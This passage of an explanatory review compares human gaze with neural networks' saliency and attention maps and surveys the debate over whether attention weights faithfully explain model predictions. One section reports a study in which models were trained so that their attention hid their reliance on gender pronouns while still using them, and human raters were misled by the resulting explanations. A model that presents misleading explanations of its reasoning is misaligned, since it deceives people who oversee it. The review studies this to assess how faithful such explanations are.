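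### A timed test of how people and networks use features

Two observers can find the same features important and still use them differently. To test whether people and networks do, Fel and colleagues took 100 pictures of animals and 100 of other things from the Clicktionary game. They used the players' choices to decide which pixels mattered most, then left between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible and replaced the rest of each picture with noise. Each of 199 people saw a picture for 0.4 seconds and had 0.55 seconds in all to press a button for "animal" or "not animal". The networks classified the same pictures, and their answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal.

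This gave one curve for people and one for each network, showing how accuracy rose as more of the features became visible. People in a hurry make mistakes even when they can see the whole object, so Fel and colleagues rescaled the curves to compare how fast they rose. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people. A standard ViT, for example, needed more of the features than people did to decide accurately.

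BagNet33, which works from small local features of the image, had the most human-like curve of the networks with ordinary training, but its saliency maps reached only 22% of the ceiling on ClickMe. This suggests that a network can resemble people in how quickly it turns features into a decision without highlighting similar regions in its saliency maps.

However, the test doesn't completely separate these two things. The pictures reveal the features that people chose, so a network that relies on the background gets little useful information until late, however it combines its evidence. The noise may also have affected the networks more than the people, because it is unlike the photographs that most of the networks were trained on.

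### The effect of training

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of training directly by comparing networks before and after they learned to play six Atari video games by trial and error. Their explanation method blurs one small spot on the screen and measures how much the network's last internal representation changes. Expert players rarely get into the situations that a poor program does, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look in those situations. Its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.56.

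The game-playing networks' saliency maps correlated with the predicted gaze at 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. More than half of the final agreement was present when the parameters were still random, probably because untrained networks already respond to conspicuous shapes and colours, which also attract the eye. Training added the rest by raising the scores of objects that affect the reward. In the game Freeway, for instance, the saliency map gradually concentrated on the chicken that the player steers across a road.

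Five copies of a network, trained from different random starting points, also highlighted much the same regions. Their maps correlated at 0.92 with one another, so the gap between 0.32 and perfect agreement was not mainly due to chance in training. Part of the gap came from how much weight distant rewards had in training. When Guo and colleagues weighted them nearly as much as immediate ones, the map for the game Breakout highlighted the counter of remaining lives. People seldom look at the counter but can remember what it showed, so this kind of disagreement reflects a limit of gaze data as much as a difference in strategy.

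The goal of training also matters. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) trained 36 ViTs on the same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. They trained half to predict the labels and half with DINO, a method that uses no labels. DINO runs two copies of a network on different crops of a picture and trains one copy to match the other's output. The trained copy gets both small and large crops while the other gets only large ones, so the network has to learn what a detail has in common with the whole scene.

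Yamamoto and colleagues then ran video clips through the networks frame by frame. They treated the highest point of each attention head's map as that head's gaze point, and measured how far it was from where viewers were looking at the same moment. The five best heads in the 12-layer DINO networks did not differ significantly from typical adults. The label-trained networks differed significantly, as did DINO networks with only 4 or 8 layers.

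The difference between the two kinds of 12-layer network must come from training, because the architecture, the pictures and the method of reading out attention were the same. But the result concerns selected heads, and a different selection would have given a much less human-like result. In the later layers of the DINO networks, about 20% of heads focused on key points such as the main character's eyes, 60% covered whole figures, and 20% attended mainly to the background. Using only the highest point of attention also ignores how the rest is spread.

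This finding seems to conflict with that of Linsley and colleagues, who found no link between training and agreement among the most accurate networks. But Yamamoto and colleagues compared attention weights with gaze, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared gradients of the final decision with clicks. Every network in the public library also finished its training on ImageNet labels, which may have removed some of the differences from earlier training.

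### Four captioning models

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to isolate the effect of architecture. A captioning model has an encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of features (196 patches in this experiment), and a decoder, which computes attention weights over that grid for each word of the caption it writes. The encoder was either a CNN or a ViT. The decoder was either a Transformer or an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next. All four combinations learned from the same captions with the same settings.

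Forty-nine students looked at 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. Twenty-two students described the scene (the Describe task), and the other 27 picked a person in it and said what that person was paying attention to (the Social task). The models also did both tasks. Christian and colleagues averaged each model's attention weights over the words of the caption and computed the rank correlation between the result and each participant's fixation map.

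The models with LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the human ceiling, and those with Transformer decoders reached 47–74%. The choice of decoder explained 43% of the variance in agreement, and the choice of encoder explained 9%. The models' percentages look high partly because the ceiling, which is the average correlation between two individuals, was only 0.27 in the Social task and 0.25 in the Describe task. Reaching 89% of it means a correlation of 0.24 or 0.22, depending on the task.

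The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the LSTM had one layer, the Transformer had four, and their parameter counts differed.

### Why nearly uniform maps scored well

The LSTM decoders' high scores are surprising because their attention maps were almost flat. The students' fixations covered the equivalent of 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The Transformers' attention was spread over about 91 to 148 patches, and the LSTMs' over 195 of the 196.

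Because rank correlation depends only on the order of the patches, a nearly flat map can score as well as one with sharp peaks. Each person also looks at only a small part of the picture, and different people choose different parts. A map that declines gently from the most likely places to the least likely fits all of them moderately well, while a sharp map that singles out one object fits badly whenever a person looked at something else. Christian and colleagues suggest that broad maps also do well because people need to explore a picture before they know what to say about it, and a broad map covers these exploratory fixations too.

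To check the effect of smoothness, they blurred all the maps by varying amounts. Blurring raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. With the best blur for each model, the LSTMs reached 90–93% of the ceiling and the Transformers 54–85%, so smoothness explains only some of the gap between decoders. The LSTMs also did better on five other measures, including Pearson correlation and normalised scanpath saliency.

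The LSTMs' maps changed little with the task. For the same picture, an LSTM's maps for the two tasks had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the average maps of the two groups of students and about 0.35 for the Transformers' maps. By this measure, the LSTMs were closer to the human value, and the Transformers' maps changed far more than people's did, although Christian and colleagues count the Transformers' sensitivity to the task as a human-like trait.

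### Removing the centre

Much of the agreement came from the middle of the picture. For each picture, Christian and colleagues also scored the average map of the students' fixations on the other 199 pictures. This map reached 94% of the ceiling in the Describe task, more than any of the four models. In the Social task, a map that marked the outlines of all the people reached 98% of the ceiling.

A map that simply favours the centre of a picture can predict where people look better than networks trained on human gaze. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, analysed webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults looking at news pictures at home. Sirotkina measured how often a map gave a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a random place in the same picture. The centre map did so 71.5% of the time, and the best of four networks trained to predict gaze did so 69.2%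 of the time. Sirotkina then replaced the random places with places where people had looked in other pictures, which cancels out the general preference for the centre. The centre map dropped to 50.2%, about the level of chance, and the four networks scored between 53.4% and 54.3%.

Christian and colleagues made a similar correction by calculating the correlation that remained after accounting for the average map, and they recalculated the ceiling in the same way. They also tested two much larger VLMs, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, without training them for the tasks. All figures in the table are percentages of the ceiling.

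| Model | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| ViT and LSTM | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| CNN and Transformer | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| ViT and Transformer | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |

All four captioning models still agreed with people after the correction, so their maps contain information about the particular picture. The LSTMs still agreed with people more than the Transformers did, but by a smaller margin, and with a CNN encoder the difference in the Describe task was no longer statistically significant. The advantage of CNN encoders held up less well. With an LSTM decoder, it nearly disappeared in the Social task and reversed in the Describe task.

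Before the correction, Molmo was about level with the best of the small models, which has roughly a hundredth as many parameters. After it, Molmo was clearly ahead of all four small models. Molmo also uses a Transformer to write its text, so a general limit of that architecture cannot explain the low scores of the small Transformer decoders. Scale alone doesn't guarantee agreement with people, since Qwen3.5 did worse than Molmo on every comparison. Molmo's attention maps had a finer grid, 28 by 28 patches against 8 by 8 for Qwen3.5, which may explain some of the difference.

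### Choosing the best head

The scores for Transformers also depend on which attention head is scored. An LSTM decoder has one attention map per word, but the small Transformer decoders had 32, one for each of eight heads in four layers. Christian and colleagues reported the head that agreed best with human fixations. To avoid choosing a head that matched only by chance, they divided the 200 pictures into five groups, chose the head on four groups and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been used for scoring. For each small Transformer and task, the same head was chosen all five times.

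This procedure shows that the head's score holds for new pictures. It doesn't make the head representative of the model, because human data still determined the choice among the 32 maps. This choice favours the Transformers, which makes the LSTMs' lead more convincing. It favours the large models even more, since Molmo had 784 heads to choose from and Qwen3.5 had 128. Molmo's score therefore means that one of its 784 heads distributes attention much as people do, but it doesn't show whether Molmo's captions depend on that head.

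### Birds, chest X-rays and faces

Stefani and colleagues compared a CNN, a ViT and Vision Mamba on classification. Vision Mamba processes image patches in sequence, in both directions, and updates a running summary at each step. They explained the CNN's predictions with Grad-CAM and two variants that weight the feature maps without gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and measures the resulting class score, while Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and measures the drop in that score. For the ViT and Vision Mamba, they used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer, working back to the pixels. Each cell below gives the Jensen-Shannon similarity to human gaze, followed by the Pearson correlation.

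| Model and explanation method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Grad-CAM | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| CNN, Score-CAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| CNN, Ablation-CAM | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.64, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ViT | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| ViT, mostly frozen | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

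On birds and faces, the CNN's explanations matched human gaze best and Vision Mamba's matched it worst. Each architecture had its own explanation methods, so these differences may partly reflect the methods rather than the architectures. On the X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM for the same CNN and images raised Jensen-Shannon similarity from 0.55 to 0.74 and more than doubled the Pearson correlation. The CNN was far ahead of the ViT on both measures with Score-CAM, but with Grad-CAM it was only slightly ahead on Jensen-Shannon similarity and level on Pearson correlation.

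On birds and faces, the CNN's three methods gave similar results, and all of them beat the ViT. That is better evidence for a real difference between the models, but the three methods work in similar ways. They all combine the same 14 by 14 feature maps and enlarge the result into a smooth blob, while the ViT's map has a 28 by 28 grid. Gaze maps are also smooth, and in the captioning experiment blurring alone raised agreement by up to 14 points, so the CNN's lead could be partly due to its coarser maps. Applying the same blur to every map would test this.

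Stefani and colleagues also trained the models differently, adjusting all the parameters of the main ViT but only the final layer and the class token in Vision Mamba. The class token is an extra input position that collects information for the classification.

Vision Mamba has the highest Jensen-Shannon similarity in the table, 0.82 on the X-rays, but its Pearson correlation there is −0.01, so the high similarity is weak evidence of agreement. Two broad maps can produce this combination without sharing any particular region, as the four-cell example showed. Vision Mamba was also the least accurate model on the X-rays, classifying 64% correctly, compared with 79% for the CNN and 81% for the ViT.

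The frozen ViT is a better-controlled comparison because it has the same architecture and explanation method as the ordinary ViT. Stefani and colleagues kept its pretrained parameters fixed and trained only the final layer and the class token. On the X-rays, freezing raised the Jensen-Shannon similarity from 0.48 to 0.65, and they suggest that it may preserve more meaningful explanations in medical imaging. The other results count against this, because accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and both measures of agreement fell on birds and faces. The similarity more likely rose because the frozen model's X-ray maps became more diffuse.

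The face images show that human and model maps can correlate highly even when they emphasize different regions. People looked mainly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the CNN's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. The correlation was still about 0.7, probably because both kinds of map have high values on the face and low values around it. The tasks also differed, since the CNN had to name the emotion, for which the mouth is informative, while the people were looking freely.

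### Text

None of these comparisons shows how far language models agree with people about which words matter. Readers' eyes mostly follow the order of the text and rest longer on long or rare words, whether or not those words decide the answer. Comparisons with reading gaze therefore need to control for word length, frequency and position, just as comparisons on pictures need to control for people's tendency to look at the centre.

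## What do attention weights fail to explain?

Some captioning models and vision transformers have attention weights that partly match human gaze. This match helps explain a model's answers only if the answers depended on the positions with high weights. Researchers have tested for this dependence since 2019, first in small text classifiers and later in language models and VLMs. They disagree about both the facts and what an explanation has to achieve. Some require an explanation to be faithful, while others accept one that is merely plausible.

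### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer computes the answer from that sum. They trained the model on seven two-way classification tasks, with texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge notes, and also used datasets for answering questions and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

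"Attention is not Explanation" compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the change in output when that word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Attention weights had an average tau of 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradients, depending on the dataset and class, and 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. With a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, the average tau with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84.

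Long texts contain many words that hardly matter to the answer, and their arbitrary ranking lowers tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this. But they found that gradients and deletion usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, even though the same words affected that comparison too.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights change a model's prediction. It kept each word's vector and shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times per text. In one negative film review, the model gave the word "waste" a high weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was"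 and left the prediction at 0.01. It found very different weights for many texts in most datasets. The main exception was the diabetes dataset, where a few words in the patients' notes reveal the diagnosis, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace show that an LSTM can give a negative film review the same verdict whether its attention falls mainly on "waste" or on "was". They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so a heatmap highlighting either one is misleading. But both words could be responsible if the LSTM had already copied the verdict into their vectors.

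### Why different weights can give the same output

A heatmap of attention weights doesn't show the value vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose two words have the same value vector v. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of 0.9v + 0.1v = v. Swapping the weights gives the same output, even though the heatmap now highlights the other word.

A word's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes one of length 0.1. The second contribution is about eleven times as large, but the heatmap makes the first word look nine times as important. Attention weights also can't be negative, so a word that counts against the answer looks the same as one that counts in its favour.

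Tutek and Šnajder found that near-identical vectors explain much of the effect of shuffling. The last step of these classifiers is linear, so the score for a text is a weighted average of the scores that its words' vectors would get alone:

score = Σ αᵢsᵢ

The score of a text is the weighted sum Σαᵢsᵢ, where αᵢ is the attention weight on word i and sᵢ is the score of that word's vector. In an ordinary LSTM classifier, most words, even neutral ones, had nearly the same score as the whole text. If all three words of a text score 3, the text scores 3 whatever the weights are. If one word scores 3 and two neutral words score 0.1 each, weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give the text a score of 2.71, and moving the 0.9 to a neutral word lowers it to 0.245.

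Tutek and Šnajder tried to make the weights matter more by adding a training penalty on the distance between a word's vector before and after the LSTM. They measured performance by F1, which combines how many positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive answers are right. On single sentences from film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 5.0 points for the ordinary model and 18.0 for the penalised model. On full reviews, it lowered F1 by 13.4 and 43.3 points. The penalty alone lowered F1 by about one point. The penalised models' answers therefore depended much more on how the weight was distributed among the words. This doesn't prove that the weights rank the words correctly, and Tutek and Šnajder warn that their remedy is not foolproof.

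### Erasing the parts with the highest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses a narrower and perhaps fairer test of attention. It tests whether the weights identify the important vectors among those entering the attention layer, regardless of what those vectors have absorbed from other words. It does not test whether the weights identify the important words in the original text.

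Serrano and Smith studied classifiers that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some classifiers had one attention layer over all the words. Others used attention first to combine words into sentences and then to combine sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the classifier's output.

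Removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, but the two effects were often almost the same size, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In most documents, removing the sentence with the highest weight did not change the predicted class, although the models typically weighted ten or fewer sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of weight until the predicted class changed, and compared this order with others. If the weights ranked importance well, few removals should be enough. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight worked better. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

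That comparison is stronger evidence against attention than the large number of removals. A document about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to support the decision, so the decision can stay the same after a sentence the model used is removed. But this redundancy affects both orders alike, so it cannot explain why one did better.

The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and after far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention weights ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. They tested only faithfulness, not whether the highlighted words made sense to people.

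### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, but objected to their search for alternative weights. The search chose new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained model had produced these weights. The average film review had 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers while preserving only one output, which makes it unsurprising that other solutions exist. They also argued that attention may be one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false.

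Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTM classifiers. In one, they trained the model with all attention weights fixed at the same value. F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for telling business news from world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. They dropped both datasets because a model that does not need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. F1 fell more on the diabetes notes, from 0.775 to 0.706.

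They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without any attempt to change them. The weights varied little on sentences from film reviews but a great deal on the notes of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found on those notes were less remarkable than they seemed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made the search more realistic by training a complete second model, the adversary, to reproduce the first model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. One set of parameters had to work for every text, which left much less freedom to vary the weights. The adversary still succeeded to a considerable extent. On full film reviews, one adversary had clearly different weights and an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model.

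The remaining test used the weights in a simpler network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights identify informative words, they should improve the network's performance. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from different sources.

| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
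| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much less useful on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that ordinary training produces weights with real information about the words, which an adversary cannot easily reproduce.

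However, the test measures whether the weights point to informative words, not whether the LSTM used those words. On full reviews, the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model, but the simple network reached only 0.700 using the adversary's weights. The adversary's predictions must therefore have used evidence that its weights identified poorly.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the definition of explanation. If an explanation need only be plausible, alternative weights don't undermine it, and people have to judge whether the highlighted words make sense. If it has to be faithful, accurate models with different weights are a reason for caution.

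### Models trained to hide what they use

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) penalised models for attending to particular words they needed. One task was to identify the gender of the person in a biography, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. With the pronouns hidden, BERT, a 12-layer transformer, was right 72.8% of the time. With the pronouns visible, it was always right, and on average 80.8% of its final-layer attention fell on them. After training with the penalty, that share was below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%, so the model must still have been using the pronouns.

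The manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy. When the task was to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence added, two smaller models became much less accurate, while BERT kept its accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways models got around the penalty. An LSTM copied information from the pronouns into the vectors of neighbouring words. It still classified over 99% of biographies correctly after the researchers set all attention on the pronouns to zero. A model without an encoder could not do this, so training made the pronouns' vectors longer, and even a tiny attention weight was then enough to pass on their information. When the researchers set those weights to zero, the model's accuracy dropped to about 50%.

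They also showed three graduate students the words that attention weights highlighted in a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and other physicians, partly by gender. With the original weights, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they thought it had influenced none, yet they rated how well the highlighted words captured the model's reasons at 2.67 out of 4, only slightly below the 3.00 for the original weights. The sample was small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

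The manipulated maps were plausible but unfaithful. Attention weights therefore lose much of their value as evidence once a developer has trained them to look a certain way, for example by training them to match human data. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces models with such maps.

### Layers and attention sinks

Transformers add a further difficulty because each attention layer works on the output of the layer before it. Suppose that in the first layer, the position of "bad" in "not bad" takes 80% of its content from "not" and 20% from itself. In the second layer, the classifier puts a weight of 0.9 on the position of "bad". A heatmap of the second layer would highlight "bad", even though most of the content at that position came from "not".

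Attention rollout corrects for this by multiplying the weights along each path through the layers and adding the results. "Not" receives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, and "bad" receives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the ranking reverses. The full method also averages the heads in each layer and accounts for every layer adding its result to what the position already contained. But rollout still uses only the attention weights, so it leaves out the length and direction of the value vectors and the other calculations between attention layers.

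The effect of depth also appeared in experiments that Tutek and Šnajder call preliminary. With three LSTM layers under the attention layer, shuffling the attention weights on full film reviews lowered F1 by 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 points with a single layer.

Transformers also put a large share of attention on certain positions, usually at the very start of the input, regardless of what those positions contain. These positions are called attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no position has useful information for that head. If the value vector at the sink is short, the large weight contributes almost nothing to the head's output, as in the example with a vector of length 0.01.

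An attention sink can make everything else in a heatmap look faint. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, encountered sinks while measuring how attention declines with distance in small language models. In OPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average attention fell by about 80% between 5 and 95 positions back. At 100 positions back, it jumped to more than twice its value at 5, because some measurements at that distance fell on the start of the text. They excluded that distance from their analysis.

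Dangal and Shakya also tested whether extra attention to function words, such as articles, prepositions and punctuation, would improve predictions. They raised the scores of those words before the softmax, in every head and layer. Average attention to them rose by 16% in OPT and 24% in a small Llama model, but predictions did not improve overall in any of the four models. They conclude that function words matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. The evidence for this is limited, because the increase in OPT was only from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and they confirmed it only for words a few positions away.

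### Attention compared with gradients

For a small enough model, researchers can work out mathematically what the attention weights leave out. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) studied a text classifier with one attention layer, several heads and a linear final step. They derived exact expressions for two explanations computed after training, the gradient and LIME, which removes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

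In their classifier, each head produces a weighted average of word scores, and the output is the average over the heads. The same word can have a different score in each head. If two heads both give a word a weight of 0.8, but its score is 1 in one head and −1 in the other, its average and highest attention weights are both 0.8, even though its total contribution is zero.

For a single head, differentiating the output shows how the gradient and the attention weight are related. Let f be the head's output, αₜ the weight on word t and sₜ the word's score. The gradient with respect to the word's vector is

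αₜ × [a + (sₜ − f) × b]

where a is the direction in which changing the vector raises the word's score, and b is the direction in which changing it attracts more attention. The gradient therefore contains the attention weight, but multiplies it by what the word contributes. The second term in the brackets also allows for a change in the weights themselves. Attracting more attention to a word raises the output only if the word's score is above the current average. A heatmap of the weights keeps αₜ and drops everything in the brackets.

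Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text that their model classified by sentiment. Every method gave the word "questionable" a high score, but only attention ranked "popular" first. LIME and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input could also mark words that counted against the prediction. They conclude that both gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights alone. The proof covers one layer and does not show whether gradients and LIME are themselves faithful in deep networks.

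### Sharp attention and correct answers

Users of VLMs may trust an answer more when the attention map is concentrated on one part of the picture than when it is scattered. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether concentrated attention indicates a more reliable answer in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

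One study averaged the attention weights over heads and over the words of the answer, then counted the separate regions with high attention. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between this count and whether the answer was correct was 0.001. For a measure of how widely the attention was spread, the correlation was −0.012. A classifier trained to predict correctness from several such features was right only 52–55% of the time.

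The weights carried some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on attention data from all 32 layers of one model scored a correct answer above a wrong one 72.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. But a classifier that used the model's internal vectors from a single layer did so 95.6% of the time.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model told not to use a certain word in contexts that strongly suggested it. The model's average attention to the forbidden word was nearly the same when it used the word anyway (0.011) as when it complied (0.012).

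Attention can still be relevant to the answer despite both results. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. A model can need the information in those patches and still misinterpret it. Their correlations are also based only on the shape of the attention map, so a map with a single sharp peak scores the same whether the peak is on the right object or the wrong one.

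### The right region and the wrong answer

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions about pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence, and compared the attention inside and outside the boxes. Early layers gave most of their attention to the text of the question. Later layers concentrated on small parts of the picture, which tended to be inside the boxes even when the answer was wrong.

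How well attention matched the boxes depended on the choice of layers. Liu and colleagues used about 100 annotated examples to find the best 10% of layers in each model. In six models, the map from those layers gave a patch inside a box a higher value than a patch outside it 79–85% of the time. Averaging all the layers gave only 57–76%. Human data had therefore determined which layers represented each model, as with the best attention head in a captioning model.

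They then used the attention map to darken the rest of the picture and asked the question again. Among the four models that supplied their own maps, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, it rose from 69.3% to 75.3%. Since the map came from the model itself, the model had located evidence that it did not fully use the first time. This kind of attention helps find the evidence, but its agreement with the human boxes does not guarantee a correct answer.

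A drop in accuracy after masking is better evidence of dependence if it is compared with the drop from random masking, because removing any part of a picture can lower accuracy. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) made this comparison on questions about small details. Its model answered 83.8% correctly with the full picture, 77.7% with random regions masked, and 36.5% with the same number of highest-attention regions masked. The attention map therefore marked regions that mattered to the answer.

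That result is much stronger than the one for LLaVA and PaliGemma, but it concerns a different kind of attention. Zhu and colleagues added a module to a VLM. For each step of the reasoning, the module collects information from the picture and passes it on as 32 vectors. The map shows the attention weights inside this module. Training also rewarded the module when the answer was correct and its map resembled one from another VLM. A VLM's ordinary attention heads have no such role or training, so the result does not carry over to them. The questions also favoured a large effect, because if the answer depends on one small object, any mask that covers it will make the question hard for any model.

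### When attention weights are usable evidence

Attention weights are most reliable as an explanation when the model can do little to mix the parts of the input before weighing them. In the text classifiers without a contextual encoder, they agreed fairly well with gradients and ranked importance about as well as gradients did. They can also help answer narrower questions than why a model gave an answer. For instance, Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Clark and colleagues (2019) in which BERT's attention was informative about grammar.

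In a deep network, an attention heatmap is a hypothesis about what the answer depended on. To test it, a researcher can mask the parts with high weights and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from random masks of the same size. For photographs, a stricter comparison would use masks placed where attention usually falls, since the subject is often in the middle and covering it would hurt any model. Replacing the attention weights with equal ones can show whether the model needs them at all. It also helps to know whether anyone trained the weights to look a certain way.

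The captioning models whose attention agreed best with human gaze have not met this standard. Their attention weights were almost equal across the picture. If making the weights exactly equal left the captions unchanged, the agreement with gaze would not explain how the models chose their words.

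## Are explanation methods that work on any model more reliable?

Covering part of a picture and rerunning the model can test an existing attention map or produce a new map. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE all change the input, record the output and calculate importance from the results. They need no parameters, gradients or attention weights, so they are model-agnostic in the original sense. Unlike attention weights, their scores are all based on the model's measured behaviour. Their weaknesses are that they require a choice about what a missing part looks like and that they measure different things about the same prediction.

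### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one region of the image with a neutral value such as grey, runs the model again and records how far the score for the predicted class falls:

occlusion score of a region = f(whole image) − f(image with the region covered)

If a classifier gives "duck" a score of 0.90 for the whole picture and 0.30 with the bill covered, the bill's score is the difference, 0.60. A region that counts against the class gets a negative score. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, and Stefani and colleagues note that covering pixels one at a time can take several hours per image. Covering larger patches is faster but gives a coarser map.

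### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for images:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. For text, the parts are words.
2. Make many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and record the model's probability for the class on each copy.
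3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy differs more from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the visible superpixels to the recorded probabilities, using no more than a chosen number of superpixels. The coefficients are the saliency scores.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy, f(z) is the model's probability, g(z) is the weighted sum and π(z) is the weight of the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues set π(z) to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

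In a well-known example, LIME was applied to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were labeled atheism, so the classifier was relying on a shortcut in the message headers.

The method can attribute a prediction only to the parts of the input it switches on and off. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain the label. A weighted sum also fits the model poorly when the model's output changes irregularly even among inputs close to the original, though users can measure the fit on the sampled copies.

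### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of contributions from its parts. Their own method, SHAP, calculates these contributions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Start with no parts of the input and add them one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average credit over every possible order:

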